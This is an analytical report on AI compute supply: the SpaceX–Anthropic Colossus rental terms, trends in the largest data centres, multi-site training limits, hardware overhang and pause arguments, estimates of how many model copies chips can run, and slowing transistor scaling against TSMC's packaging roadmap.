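The agreements also covered part of Colossus 2, a newer site nearby. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

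The total is misleading because neither side had committed to three years. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that the minimum term was six months, since notice could be given only after the first three. Musk said SpaceX wanted the short term so that it could reclaim the chips if it needed them. A project that rents chips from a competitor can therefore lose them as quickly as it got them.

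Anthropic seems to have paid a high price for speed. SpaceX described the capacity as about 325,000 GPUs. If the roughly 100,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1 were Blackwell chips, the total was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic paid a little over $3 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI assumes $1.20 to $1.50 for Meta's long contracts in late 2025. The general rise in rental prices explains only part of the gap.

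The two companies had expanded the deal several times by October. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic may now spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, probably in December 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that either company could have left by early November 2026 under the original terms, but neither can leave before April 2027 under the new ones.

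Renting out Colossus 1 added nothing to the world's stock of chips, since Anthropic gained only what SpaceXAI gave up. SpaceX also agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026. Few owners of a large site would have a reason to rent it out. One of SpaceX's reasons was that, as Bloomberg reported, it was struggling to use Colossus 1 together with its other data centres.

### The largest sites

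Epoch AI finds that the computing speed of the largest AI data centre has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. The trend rests on only ten record-setting observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

| Date | Largest site | Main users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
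| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,110,000 |

The world's stock of AI compute has grown about as fast, so the largest site's share of it has stayed fairly steady. The Indiana campus held about 3 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

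Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is nearly seven times the cost of Colossus 1 when it set its first record, for 11 times the computing speed. The cost per H100-equivalent fell from about $53,000 to $32,000.

SpaceXAI again built quickly. It began clearing land in February 2025 and had 278,000 H100-equivalents running by October and 1.1 million by the following June. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported in autumn 2025, citing SemiAnalysis, that the site might reach a gigawatt in another three months, but Epoch AI estimates that it was still at 946 megawatts in June 2026.

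xAI started both Memphis sites with an existing building, and for Colossus 2 it brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Cleanview, which tracks such projects, reports that the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental groups sued over the turbines in April 2026, claiming that xAI was running them without permits. The company replied that its data centres could not function without them. Other developers may find it hard to build as quickly.

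The next record may take longer. In mid-2026 Epoch AI expected no site to become much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two sites with 3.5 million or more H100-equivalents would near completion. One of them is Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. In August, however, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would grow to 1.8 million H100-equivalents by February 2027, at a total cost of $58 billion, which would mean the trend had hardly slowed.

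### Using many sites for one training run

OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the largest site it used, which it shared with Microsoft, held 370,000. Anthropic's largest site held about 40 percent of its compute. A developer can use all its chips in one training run only if distant sites can work together well enough.

In the usual method of training, each group of chips processes different examples and calculates how to adjust the model. All the groups must then combine their adjustments before the next step. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, about two terabytes must travel between sites at every step. A connection that carries one terabit per second takes 16 seconds to send that much. If the calculation also takes 16 seconds and the chips wait for the transfer, they are idle half the time.

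Developers can use faster connections, send data while the chips are calculating, or combine the adjustments less often, though combining them less often may make the training less effective. They can't do much about latency, the delay before a signal arrives, because light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. This delay matters little when chips exchange data only once per step. But some methods divide a single calculation among many chips that must exchange results many times per step, so those chips need to be close together.

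Mixing different types of chip can also leave the faster ones idle. If a GB200 and an H100 receive equal amounts of work, the GB200 finishes in 40 percent of the time the H100 takes, then waits for it. A developer can give the faster chips more work, but must then balance the load throughout the run.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that latency and mismatched chips both hampered SpaceX's attempts to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Colossus 1 mostly contains Nvidia's older Hopper chips, while Colossus 2 contains only Blackwell chips. This is second-hand evidence about one company, and other developers may have solved the problem. But the two sites are in the same city and use chips from the same manufacturer, so connecting them should be easier than most cases.

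Work that needs little communication is much easier to spread out. Anthropic has software that distributes jobs among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. One site can run experiments while another serves customers, and neither has to wait for the other. A project that quadruples its compute by adding distant sites can run four times as many small experiments or copies of a model, but it may not be able to train a model with four times the compute.

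So far, the size of the largest site may not have limited training runs much. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000.

### Could a government pool several companies' chips?

A government could try to overcome owners' reluctance by ordering companies to combine their hardware. All five developers in the table are American, so the US government could in principle give the order to all of them. The central estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51 percent of the compute then running.

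That is 3.5 times what OpenAI had, five times what Anthropic had and ten times what SpaceXAI had. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year, so pooling would have given it about 11 months of normal growth, and it could do this only once. If the whole pool ran one training run as a single machine, 3.5 times the compute would add about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the earlier estimate of 15 points for each tenfold increase.

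The work displaced by the pool would depend on which chips the government took. If every company split its compute between research and serving customers as evenly as OpenAI does, a pool of only the research chips would still have 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute. Customers would notice nothing at first, but four of the five companies would have to abandon their own research. Also taking the chips that serve customers would double the pool to seven times OpenAI's research compute, but it would shut down ChatGPT, which has around a billion users, along with Claude, Gemini and the businesses that depend on them.

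A government could instead seize all the compute the five hyperscalers own. They held 71 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running, so the government would have had about 11 million, or 6.5 times OpenAI's total. That figure already includes much of OpenAI's compute, because OpenAI rents from Microsoft and Oracle. The rest would come from cloud customers in every industry and from the systems behind Google's and Meta's advertising.

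Such a pool would be poorly suited to one very large training run. About three quarters of Google's AI compute is in TPUs, roughly half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2 chips, and OpenAI used almost only Nvidia GPUs. Engineers would have to adapt the training software to each type of chip and connect sites across the country. The government could use the pool much sooner to run more copies of an existing model, if that model already had software for all three types.

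## Is there spare hardware that a new AI could quickly use?

A developer that finishes a much better model can load it onto existing chips far sooner than anyone can build new ones. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains that if there are already enough computers to run many copies of a powerful AI (a hardware overhang), one such system would quickly become many. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be very expensive and stay rare.

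A simple measure of overhang is *H*/*h*, where *H* is the hardware a project can get within weeks and *h* is the hardware one copy needs. This ratio is the number of copies the project can run, and a ratio of 1 means there is no overhang.

### Moravec's forecast

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap hardware to come first and software to follow. He estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second. A computer would therefore need 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives about 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

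The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain's computing power within a decade. He didn't think anyone would use them for AI, because a machine that cost tens of millions of dollars would be more valuable for other work than for imitating one human being. He thought AI would have to wait until computing power equal to a brain's cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

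Moravec blamed the same economics for AI's slow start. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but most AI researchers were still using machines of about 1 MIPS, because funding shrank and more groups had to share it. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one. If it was the typical one, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec answered that concentrating all the equipment at 1 percent of the sites would have put those sites about seven years ahead, but the field would probably have lost 90 percent of its funding.

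Moravec's price forecast has held up fairly well. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, an H100 has about ten times the power he assigned to the brain. Colossus 2 cost $32,000 per H100-equivalent, so the computing power he assigned to one brain costs about $3,200. But developers didn't wait for that price before using machines worth billions of dollars for AI. Moravec had described a good reason not to wait. A large computer can train a program once and many smaller machines can then run copies of it, so a supercomputer used this way produces far more than one artificial worker.

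### Why a later arrival could be more abrupt

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The coming technological singularity* (1993) that devising the software would probably be tricky and involve many false starts. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined what would follow if he was right. They started from a forecast, made in various forms by Moravec, Vinge and others, that computing power beyond the brain's would become cheap within several decades and the software would probably follow within another two decades. On this forecast, human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

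Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, accepted the premise about hardware but doubted that software would follow as easily. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done one after another. Ten thousand researchers probably couldn't achieve more in one year than a thousand could in ten.

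The argument about timing then goes as follows:

1. More hardware makes a finished AI more effective.
2. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, so a takeoff can go no faster than the growth of hardware.
3. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will continue to improve after it has become good enough for human-level AI. When the software finally arrives, there will be enough hardware to run many copies at once.
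4. People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and gradual takeoff, and people who are pessimistic about it should expect a late and sharp one.

The later the software arrives, the larger the jump. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a ten-year delay multiplies *H*/*h* by about 100 for a project with a fixed budget, and a twenty-year delay by about 10,000.

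Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. But that conclusion assumes the software arrives more or less all at once. If AI programs improve a little every year, then by the time human-level AI arrives, people will already be using the new hardware to run slightly worse AI. The argument also covers only the computing power needed to run an AI. Training a modern AI takes far more, which matters a great deal for step 2.

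### Would developers leave hardware unused?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same objection as the commenter on Grace's guide, that developers would use up any spare hardware before AI reached human level. Developers who held back while a design showed promise would "leave money on the table".

An overhang could still arise if the software improved abruptly. If a new design didn't work at all until its last component was in place, nobody would have had a reason to give it a large cluster the week before. But anyone proposing this scenario has to explain why the software would arrive so suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in the comments on the essay, found that important inventions had almost always been preceded by weaker versions. He considered nuclear weapons the best counterexample, and in that case there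 was a wide physical gap between the energy of chemical and nuclear reactions.

A project might also lack money. A small team could build a convincing prototype and attract an investor with a thousand times its budget. This would give the team a large overhang, although it would still have to find the chips. This scenario does not fit OpenAI or Anthropic well, because they persuaded their investors years ago.

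Finally, the chips might be busy with other work. The five leading American developers used only about 40 to 50 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a new AI earned more per chip than advertising systems or ordinary cloud services, its developer could outbid their operators for chips. These chips are a reserve, but long contracts and competing bidders limit how quickly one project could get them.

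Hardware is currently scarce, and there is no large stock of idle AI chips that better software could use. Developers reserve capacity more than a year ahead and rent chips from their competitors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

An overhang can still develop after a new model arrives, as engineers make it cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget could run 13 times as many copies of an equally good model a year later. The same chips might not run that many, because part of the fall may come from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

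### Running copies on the chips that trained the model

Even a developer with no idle chips can run many copies of a new model, because the chips that trained it become available when training ends.

Let *N* be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* the number of tokens in its training text. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2*N*. If training lasts *T* seconds, the chips perform 6*ND*/*T* FLOP per second. Working at the same rate afterwards, they can generate

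$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T} \text{ tokens per second}$$

The number of copies that the training chips can run doesn't depend on the model's size. A larger model takes more compute to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also takes proportionally more chips. If the model trains on *D* tokens in *T* seconds and each copy generates *v* tokens per second, the chips can run 3*D*/(*Tv*) copies.

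Training a model about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 1,800 H100s if each achieves 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Afterwards these chips can generate 5.2 million tokens per second, enough to run 520,000 copies of the model at 10 tokens (seven or eight words) per second each, or nearly 290 copies per chip.

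This calculation ignores memory, which can run out first. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, according to *Lecture 10* of CSEE 4121, a university course on data systems. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 GB, so it won't fit on one chip. Four H100s have 320 GB, which leaves 180 GB for running copies. The copies share the same parameters, but each needs its own working memory, the key-value (KV) cache, for the text it has processed so far. If each cache takes 1 GB, four chips can hold 180 copies and all 1,800 chips can hold 81,000. If the copies need 10 GB each to read long documents, the total falls to 8,100.

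Fewer copies can each run faster, but memory also limits their speed, because the chips must read the parameters and caches from memory for every new token. Four H100s can read about 13.4 terabytes per second, enough to read 320 GB about 42 times a second, so each copy can generate at most 42 tokens per second. With 1 GB per copy, all the chips together generate 3.4 million tokens per second, about two thirds of what the simple formula gives. With 10 GB per copy, they generate only 340,000, less than 7 percent of what the formula gives. Communication delays between chips would lower both figures.

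*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a larger estimate for the same model. It assumes 2,000 tokens per second from each H100, close to the 1,900 in the case with 1 GB per copy. But it applies that rate to a cluster of 24,000 GPUs, which could run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second each. At the training speed assumed above, that cluster would have finished the 100-day training run in about eight days.

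A commenter on the post objected that memory would be a much tighter limit for an AI the size of a brain. If it had 100 trillion parameters, and each copy's working memory were even 1 percent of the total, a million copies would need on the order of 10 million GPUs.

The number of copies the chips can run will grow if developers use more training text. Under the Chinchilla law, they increase model size (*N*) and training text (*D*) in equal proportion, so a hundred times the training compute means ten times the text. If training takes no longer than before, the chips can then run ten times as many copies. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a similar rule of thumb, that the compute for a single inference is close to the square root of the compute for training.

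A developer also has more chips than it uses for its final training run. If that run uses a tenth of the research chips, as in the estimate for OpenAI, the developer could run ten times as many copies of the AI by stopping all other research.

Step 2 of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, that there would be little hardware for extra copies if hardware was the last obstacle, therefore doesn't fit modern AI. A model that needs all of a developer's hardware for training could have thousands or even millions of copies soon after training ends. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog notes that one training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's parameters being able to run many copies.

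How abrupt this would be depends on the previous model. If the developer's chips were already running 500,000 copies of a model that was almost as good, the change would be modest. It would be large only if the new model could do important work that the old one could not. Even then, running more copies would not make each copy think faster, and there may be too few copies to meet demand. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* points out that running many copies of an extremely large model might first require new computers.

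### How many digital workers could existing chips run?

The researcher Tom Davidson did the same calculation for GPT-4. According to *Counting AGIs*, he estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, assuming each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Only the extra data raises the number of copies in the formula.

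Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from the chips that OpenAI used for inference in 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents. It combines their estimated output with data on ChatGPT's use and arrives at 19 trillion tokens per day. The next step is to decide how many tokens make up a day of human work:

- People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this measure, OpenAI could deploy 80 million workers.
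- GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. By this measure, the number is 2.4 million to 24 million.
- Dividing the chips' computing speed by an estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000.

Epoch AI combines the first two measures into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million people.

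01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the whole world's compute could support only 6.8 million digital employees. One of its methods calculates how many the AI industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion would pay for. This measures what customers were buying, which may be much less than the chips could supply. The post also assumes that each employee generates 100 tokens per second throughout the working day, 12 times as many as in Epoch AI's measure based on human thought.

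Shiller (2026) forecasts in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. He counts AI systems by their roles and by traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, without assuming that they are conscious. A hundred virtual friends running on one cluster count as a hundred minds, even if most of them are idle at any given moment. He thinks people's interest in such systems is more likely than compute to limit their number.

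| Source | Hardware or market | One worker, copy or mind | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, in *Counting AGIs* | Chips that trained GPT-4 | 10 tokens per second | 300,000 |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* | 24,000 GPUs | 40 tokens per second | 1.2 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | One day of human work per day | 7 million |
| 01.me | AI services worldwide, early 2026 | 100 tokens per second, 40 hours per week | 6.8 million |
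| Shiller | World, early 2030s | A system with its own role and certain mind-like traits | Hundreds of millions |

Epoch AI's median estimate implies about 15 AI workers per H100-equivalent. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could together have run about 230 million of them, with a range from 13 million to 10 billion. The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. But every owner would have had to stop using the chips to train models, run experiments and choose advertisements. In October 2026 Epoch AI predicted that the AI data centres being built could support more AI agents than the US has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them.

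### Would a pause in training build up an overhang?

Some opponents of an AI pause argue that chips would continue to improve and accumulate while developers could not train larger models, and that developers could then catch up all at once when the pause ended. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates the concern with a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities that governments then lift completely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this kind of overhang by how many orders of magnitude leading developers could quickly add to their training compute if allowed.

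OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument in 2023 to justify moving fast. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls this a hollow excuse because Altman then rushed to build far more hardware. The expansion is a reason to doubt how much the argument influenced him, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

A stronger reply is that lower demand would also slow chip production. Suppose a two-year pause begins with 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, and no chips wear out. If the stock continued to triple every year, it would reach 180 million, nine times the original number. If annual sales stayed at 13 million, it would reach 46 million, or 2.3 times. If sales fell by half, it would reach 33 million, or 1.65 times. Lower sales would also leave chip makers with less money and less reason to develop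 better designs.

How far chip sales fell would depend on what governments banned. If they only limited the size of training runs, customers would still want to use existing models, and demand for those already seems to be outgrowing supply, so chip makers would probably keep selling many chips. But those chips would be busy serving customers, so a developer would have to give up revenue to train on them after the pause. A ban on all progress in capabilities would probably reduce sales more, since many investors are betting on better models.

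Developers might also be unable to make good use of the extra chips right away. In one simple model from AI Impacts, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In another, they resume at their old rate, so a two-year pause leaves them two years behind. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two, because developers learn from each training run how to do the next. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. A pause would also reduce the revenue, investment and user data that help developers make progress.

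Heninger looked for overhangs in other technologies and concluded that there were none. A comment on the AI Impacts blog suggests that AI could be an exception, because most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. In a discussion of Heninger's article, a commenter proposed the limits on warships after the First World War as a precedent. Countries also found ways around those limits: Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty.

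*Against “argument from overhang risk”* separates the claim that an overhang would make a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it would only make a pause less helpful. The weaker claim is much easier to defend. Even if developers caught up completely, AI would be no more advanced than it would have been without the pause. The harm would have to come from the speed of the jump, which could leave researchers and governments too little time to deal with dangerous capabilities. Governments could reduce that risk by raising a limit on training compute in steps instead of removing it all at once.

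## How much does Moore's law still contribute?

People use "Moore's law" to mean at least three trends: the number of components on a chip, the power each transistor draws, and the computing speed a dollar buys. For decades all three improved together, so it rarely mattered which one people meant. The trends no longer move together, and AI chips now improve mostly for reasons other than smaller transistors.

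### What Moore claimed

Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip is so complex that too many copies come out faulty. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had doubled roughly every year. He forecast that this number would reach about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the expected pace to a doubling every two years. He credited the growth so far to larger chips and cleverer layouts as well as smaller components.

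Bostrom's version of Moore's law is a different and faster trend, in which computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. That rate gives a 100-fold gain in ten years, while doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Smaller transistors once also made chips faster without making them hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

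$$P = C V^2 f$$

*C* is its capacitance (the electric charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the number of times it switches per second. If engineers shrink every length by a factor of *k*, capacitance falls by the same factor. They can also lower the voltage and raise the switching speed by a factor of *k*, so the power per transistor falls by a factor of *k*². The same area holds *k*² times as many transistors, so the chip's total power stays the same. With *k* = 1.4, a chip has about twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and draws no more power.

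Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that switches on at a very low voltage also leaks current when it is off. If the voltage stays fixed, a chip with twice the transistors draws 1.4 times the power at the same clock speed, and twice the power if it runs 1.4 times as fast. Processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades, levelled off at a few billion cycles per second.

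Transistors kept shrinking, and chip makers used the extra ones to build more processor cores on each chip. This helped neural networks a lot because they consist mostly of multiplications and additions that a chip can do at the same time, but it did little for the many programs whose steps must run one after another. AI therefore lost less than most software did when Dennard scaling ended. Heat remained a problem, and a single AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

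### How fast AI chips improve

The rate of improvement depends on what one measures.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second per chip, always with 16-bit numbers | 1.36× | 2.3 years |
| AI performance per chip since 2015 | 1.6× | 1.5 years |
| Performance per dollar, from one chip generation to the next | 1.3× | 2.5 years |
| Performance per dollar, average purchase in 2023–2025 | 1.5× | 1.7 years |
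| FLOP per second per watt | 1.3–1.4× | 2–3 years |

The first row comes from Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, and the second and third from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Much of the gap between the first two rows is probably due to lower precision, which means storing each number in fewer bits. The chip then rounds more coarsely, but its circuits are smaller and it can fetch more numbers at once. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed.

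Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, an older summary, estimated that switching from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers on tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers) sped chips up by another factor of ten. Spread over a decade, that is a further factor of 1.26 a year. Developers can't keep shrinking numbers for long, because they now commonly use 8 or 4 bits, and going from 4 bits to 1 would allow only two more halvings, or a fourfold gain. Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

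Epoch AI estimates that the average price-performance of AI chips, meaning computing speed per dollar of hardware, rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long shows no gain. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched from Nvidia's Hopper chips to its Blackwell chips. Three years with one big change of chip generation are a weak basis for estimating a long-run trend.

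Over a decade, the older rate of one doubling every 2.5 years gives a 16-fold gain, and the recent rate gives a 54-fold gain. Both are below the 100-fold gain in Bostrom's version of Moore's law.

Estimates of how fast energy efficiency improves also vary. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives a doubling time of two years, while Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives three. Epoch AI's 2026 overview gives both growth of 40 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but these figures are inconsistent, since doubling in 2.7 years means growing by 29 percent a year. In the overview's example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as its A100 of 2020, a gain of 32 percent a year, which is closer to the lower rate.

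### More chips, better chips and more money

AI computing capacity has grown much faster than any of these rates. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over ten years, that rate would multiply it by about 9,500, roughly 300 times the increase from doubling every two years.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found the same 2.5-fold annual growth in the performance of the leading AI supercomputers. They collected data on about 500 machines and fitted a trend to 57 that had ranked among the world's top ten between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

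Summit, the leading machine in early 2019, had 27,648 chips. In March 2025, Colossus had 200,000, about seven times as many, and more than 50 times Summit's performance, so each chip was about seven times as fast. Performance grew only about 1.9-fold a year between the two machines, well below the trend, because Summit was unusually large for its time.

The 1.6-fold gain per chip also overstates how fast chips in general were improving. The average new AI chip's performance on 16-bit numbers improved 1.38-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues think the leading supercomputers did better because their owners bought the best chips available.

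Better chips usually cost more, so dividing performance growth into more chips and better chips attributes some of the effect of higher spending to better chips. The leading machines' performance rose 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year. If budgets had stayed the same, the leading machines' performance would have grown about 14-fold per decade instead of 9,500-fold.

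Epoch AI's quarterly figures on spending and price-performance make it possible to do the same calculation for AI chips sold worldwide:

| Period | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Total performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.2× | 3.8× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.1× |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.0× | 2.4× | 12× |

In 2024, buyers got more computing power mainly by spending more. In 2025, better value contributed more than extra money did. (The total for 2025 is above the 2.7-fold growth in H100-equivalents, probably because the two measures treat number formats differently.)

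Smaller transistors explain little of the jump in 2025, because Nvidia's H100 and its first Blackwell chips use closely related versions of the same manufacturing process. Each Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon, while the H100 has one. A GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, or 1.25 times as fast per piece of silicon, but Epoch AI's figures imply that it cost only about 1.4 times as much. Much of the gain for buyers therefore came from putting more silicon in each chip without raising the price in proportion.

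### TSMC's roadmap: larger packages

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, plans to build much larger processors. It prints circuits on silicon wafers through a mask, and the largest area it can print in one step, the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 millimetres. To build a processor larger than this, it joins several smaller pieces, called chiplets, in one package. Its method, CoWoS, places the chiplets side by side with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base that carries data between them.

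Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC was already mass-producing packages 5.5 times the reticle limit, with up to 12 memory stacks. It plans packages of 9.5 times the limit in 2027, 14 times in 2028 and more than 14 times by 2029. It expects the 2029 package to be slightly larger in area than a compact disc and to hold 24 compute chiplets and 24 memory stacks.

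TSMC calculates that such a package could have 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end package from 2024:

- A fourfold increase comes from smaller transistors, as TSMC moves from its N7 manufacturing process to A14.
- A 12-fold increase comes from using 24 chiplets instead of two.

The 12-fold increase is due more to expansion than to miniaturisation. If the chiplets are the same size, each package uses 12 times as much silicon, so a factory processing the same number of wafers could make only a twelfth as many packages. Its total transistor output would rise only fourfold. To make as many packages as before, TSMC would need 12 times the wafer capacity for compute chiplets, plus more packaging lines and memory.

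TSMC began making N7 chips in volume in 2018 and plans to start on A14 in 2028, so the fourfold gain would take ten years, compared with four under Moore's two-year doubling. Fourfold growth in a decade is 1.15-fold a year. Without that growth, AI computing power would still increase about 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, if nothing else changed.

Transistor density may rise even more slowly in future. Tom's Hardware puts the gain from a full new generation at 15 to 20 percent every three years, which wouldn't quite double density in a decade. The version that follows A14 a year later should add only 6 percent. Smaller transistors can also use less energy, a benefit that density doesn't measure.

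TSMC's plan would increase the number of components per package 48-fold in five years, while Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give less than a sixfold increase. Moore wrote in 1965 that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts, packaged separately and then connected. But his law was about components getting cheaper, and putting 12 times as much silicon in a package does not make the silicon cheaper.

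The comparison also overstates the improvement from the new packages. Few, if any, leading AI chips of 2024 consisted of two N7 chiplets, and Nvidia was already using a denser process. TSMC also counts stacked chiplets, where the lower one may overheat. Designers often use the lower chiplet for memory instead of computing, which would cut the increase to 24-fold.

Tom's Hardware expects the packages to cost about ten times as much as those of the mid-2020s. At that price, buyers would get 4.8 times as many compute transistors per dollar after five years, or 2.4 times if half the chiplets hold memory. That is an improvement of 19 to 37 percent a year, in line with the long-run trend in price-performance.

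### Why memory can matter more than FLOP

A large package also keeps memory close to the processors, which can help an AI developer more than extra transistors. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it must do about 300 FLOP for every byte it reads to run at full speed.

Generating one token for a single user takes about two FLOP per model parameter. At 16-bit precision, each parameter is two bytes, so the chip does only one FLOP per byte it reads from memory and leaves more than 99 percent of its computing speed unused. If it serves 300 users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it 300 times. But each user has a separate KV cache, so long documents leave memory for fewer users and require the chip to read more data for every token.

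Faster arithmetic doesn't help much in that situation, and memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's older summary, memory capacity and bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) doubled every four years, while FLOP per second doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, memory would improve less than sixfold over a decade and arithmetic about 20-fold, before counting gains from lower precision. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) calls data movement the dominant bottleneck and notes that chips now use more energy moving data than computing with it.

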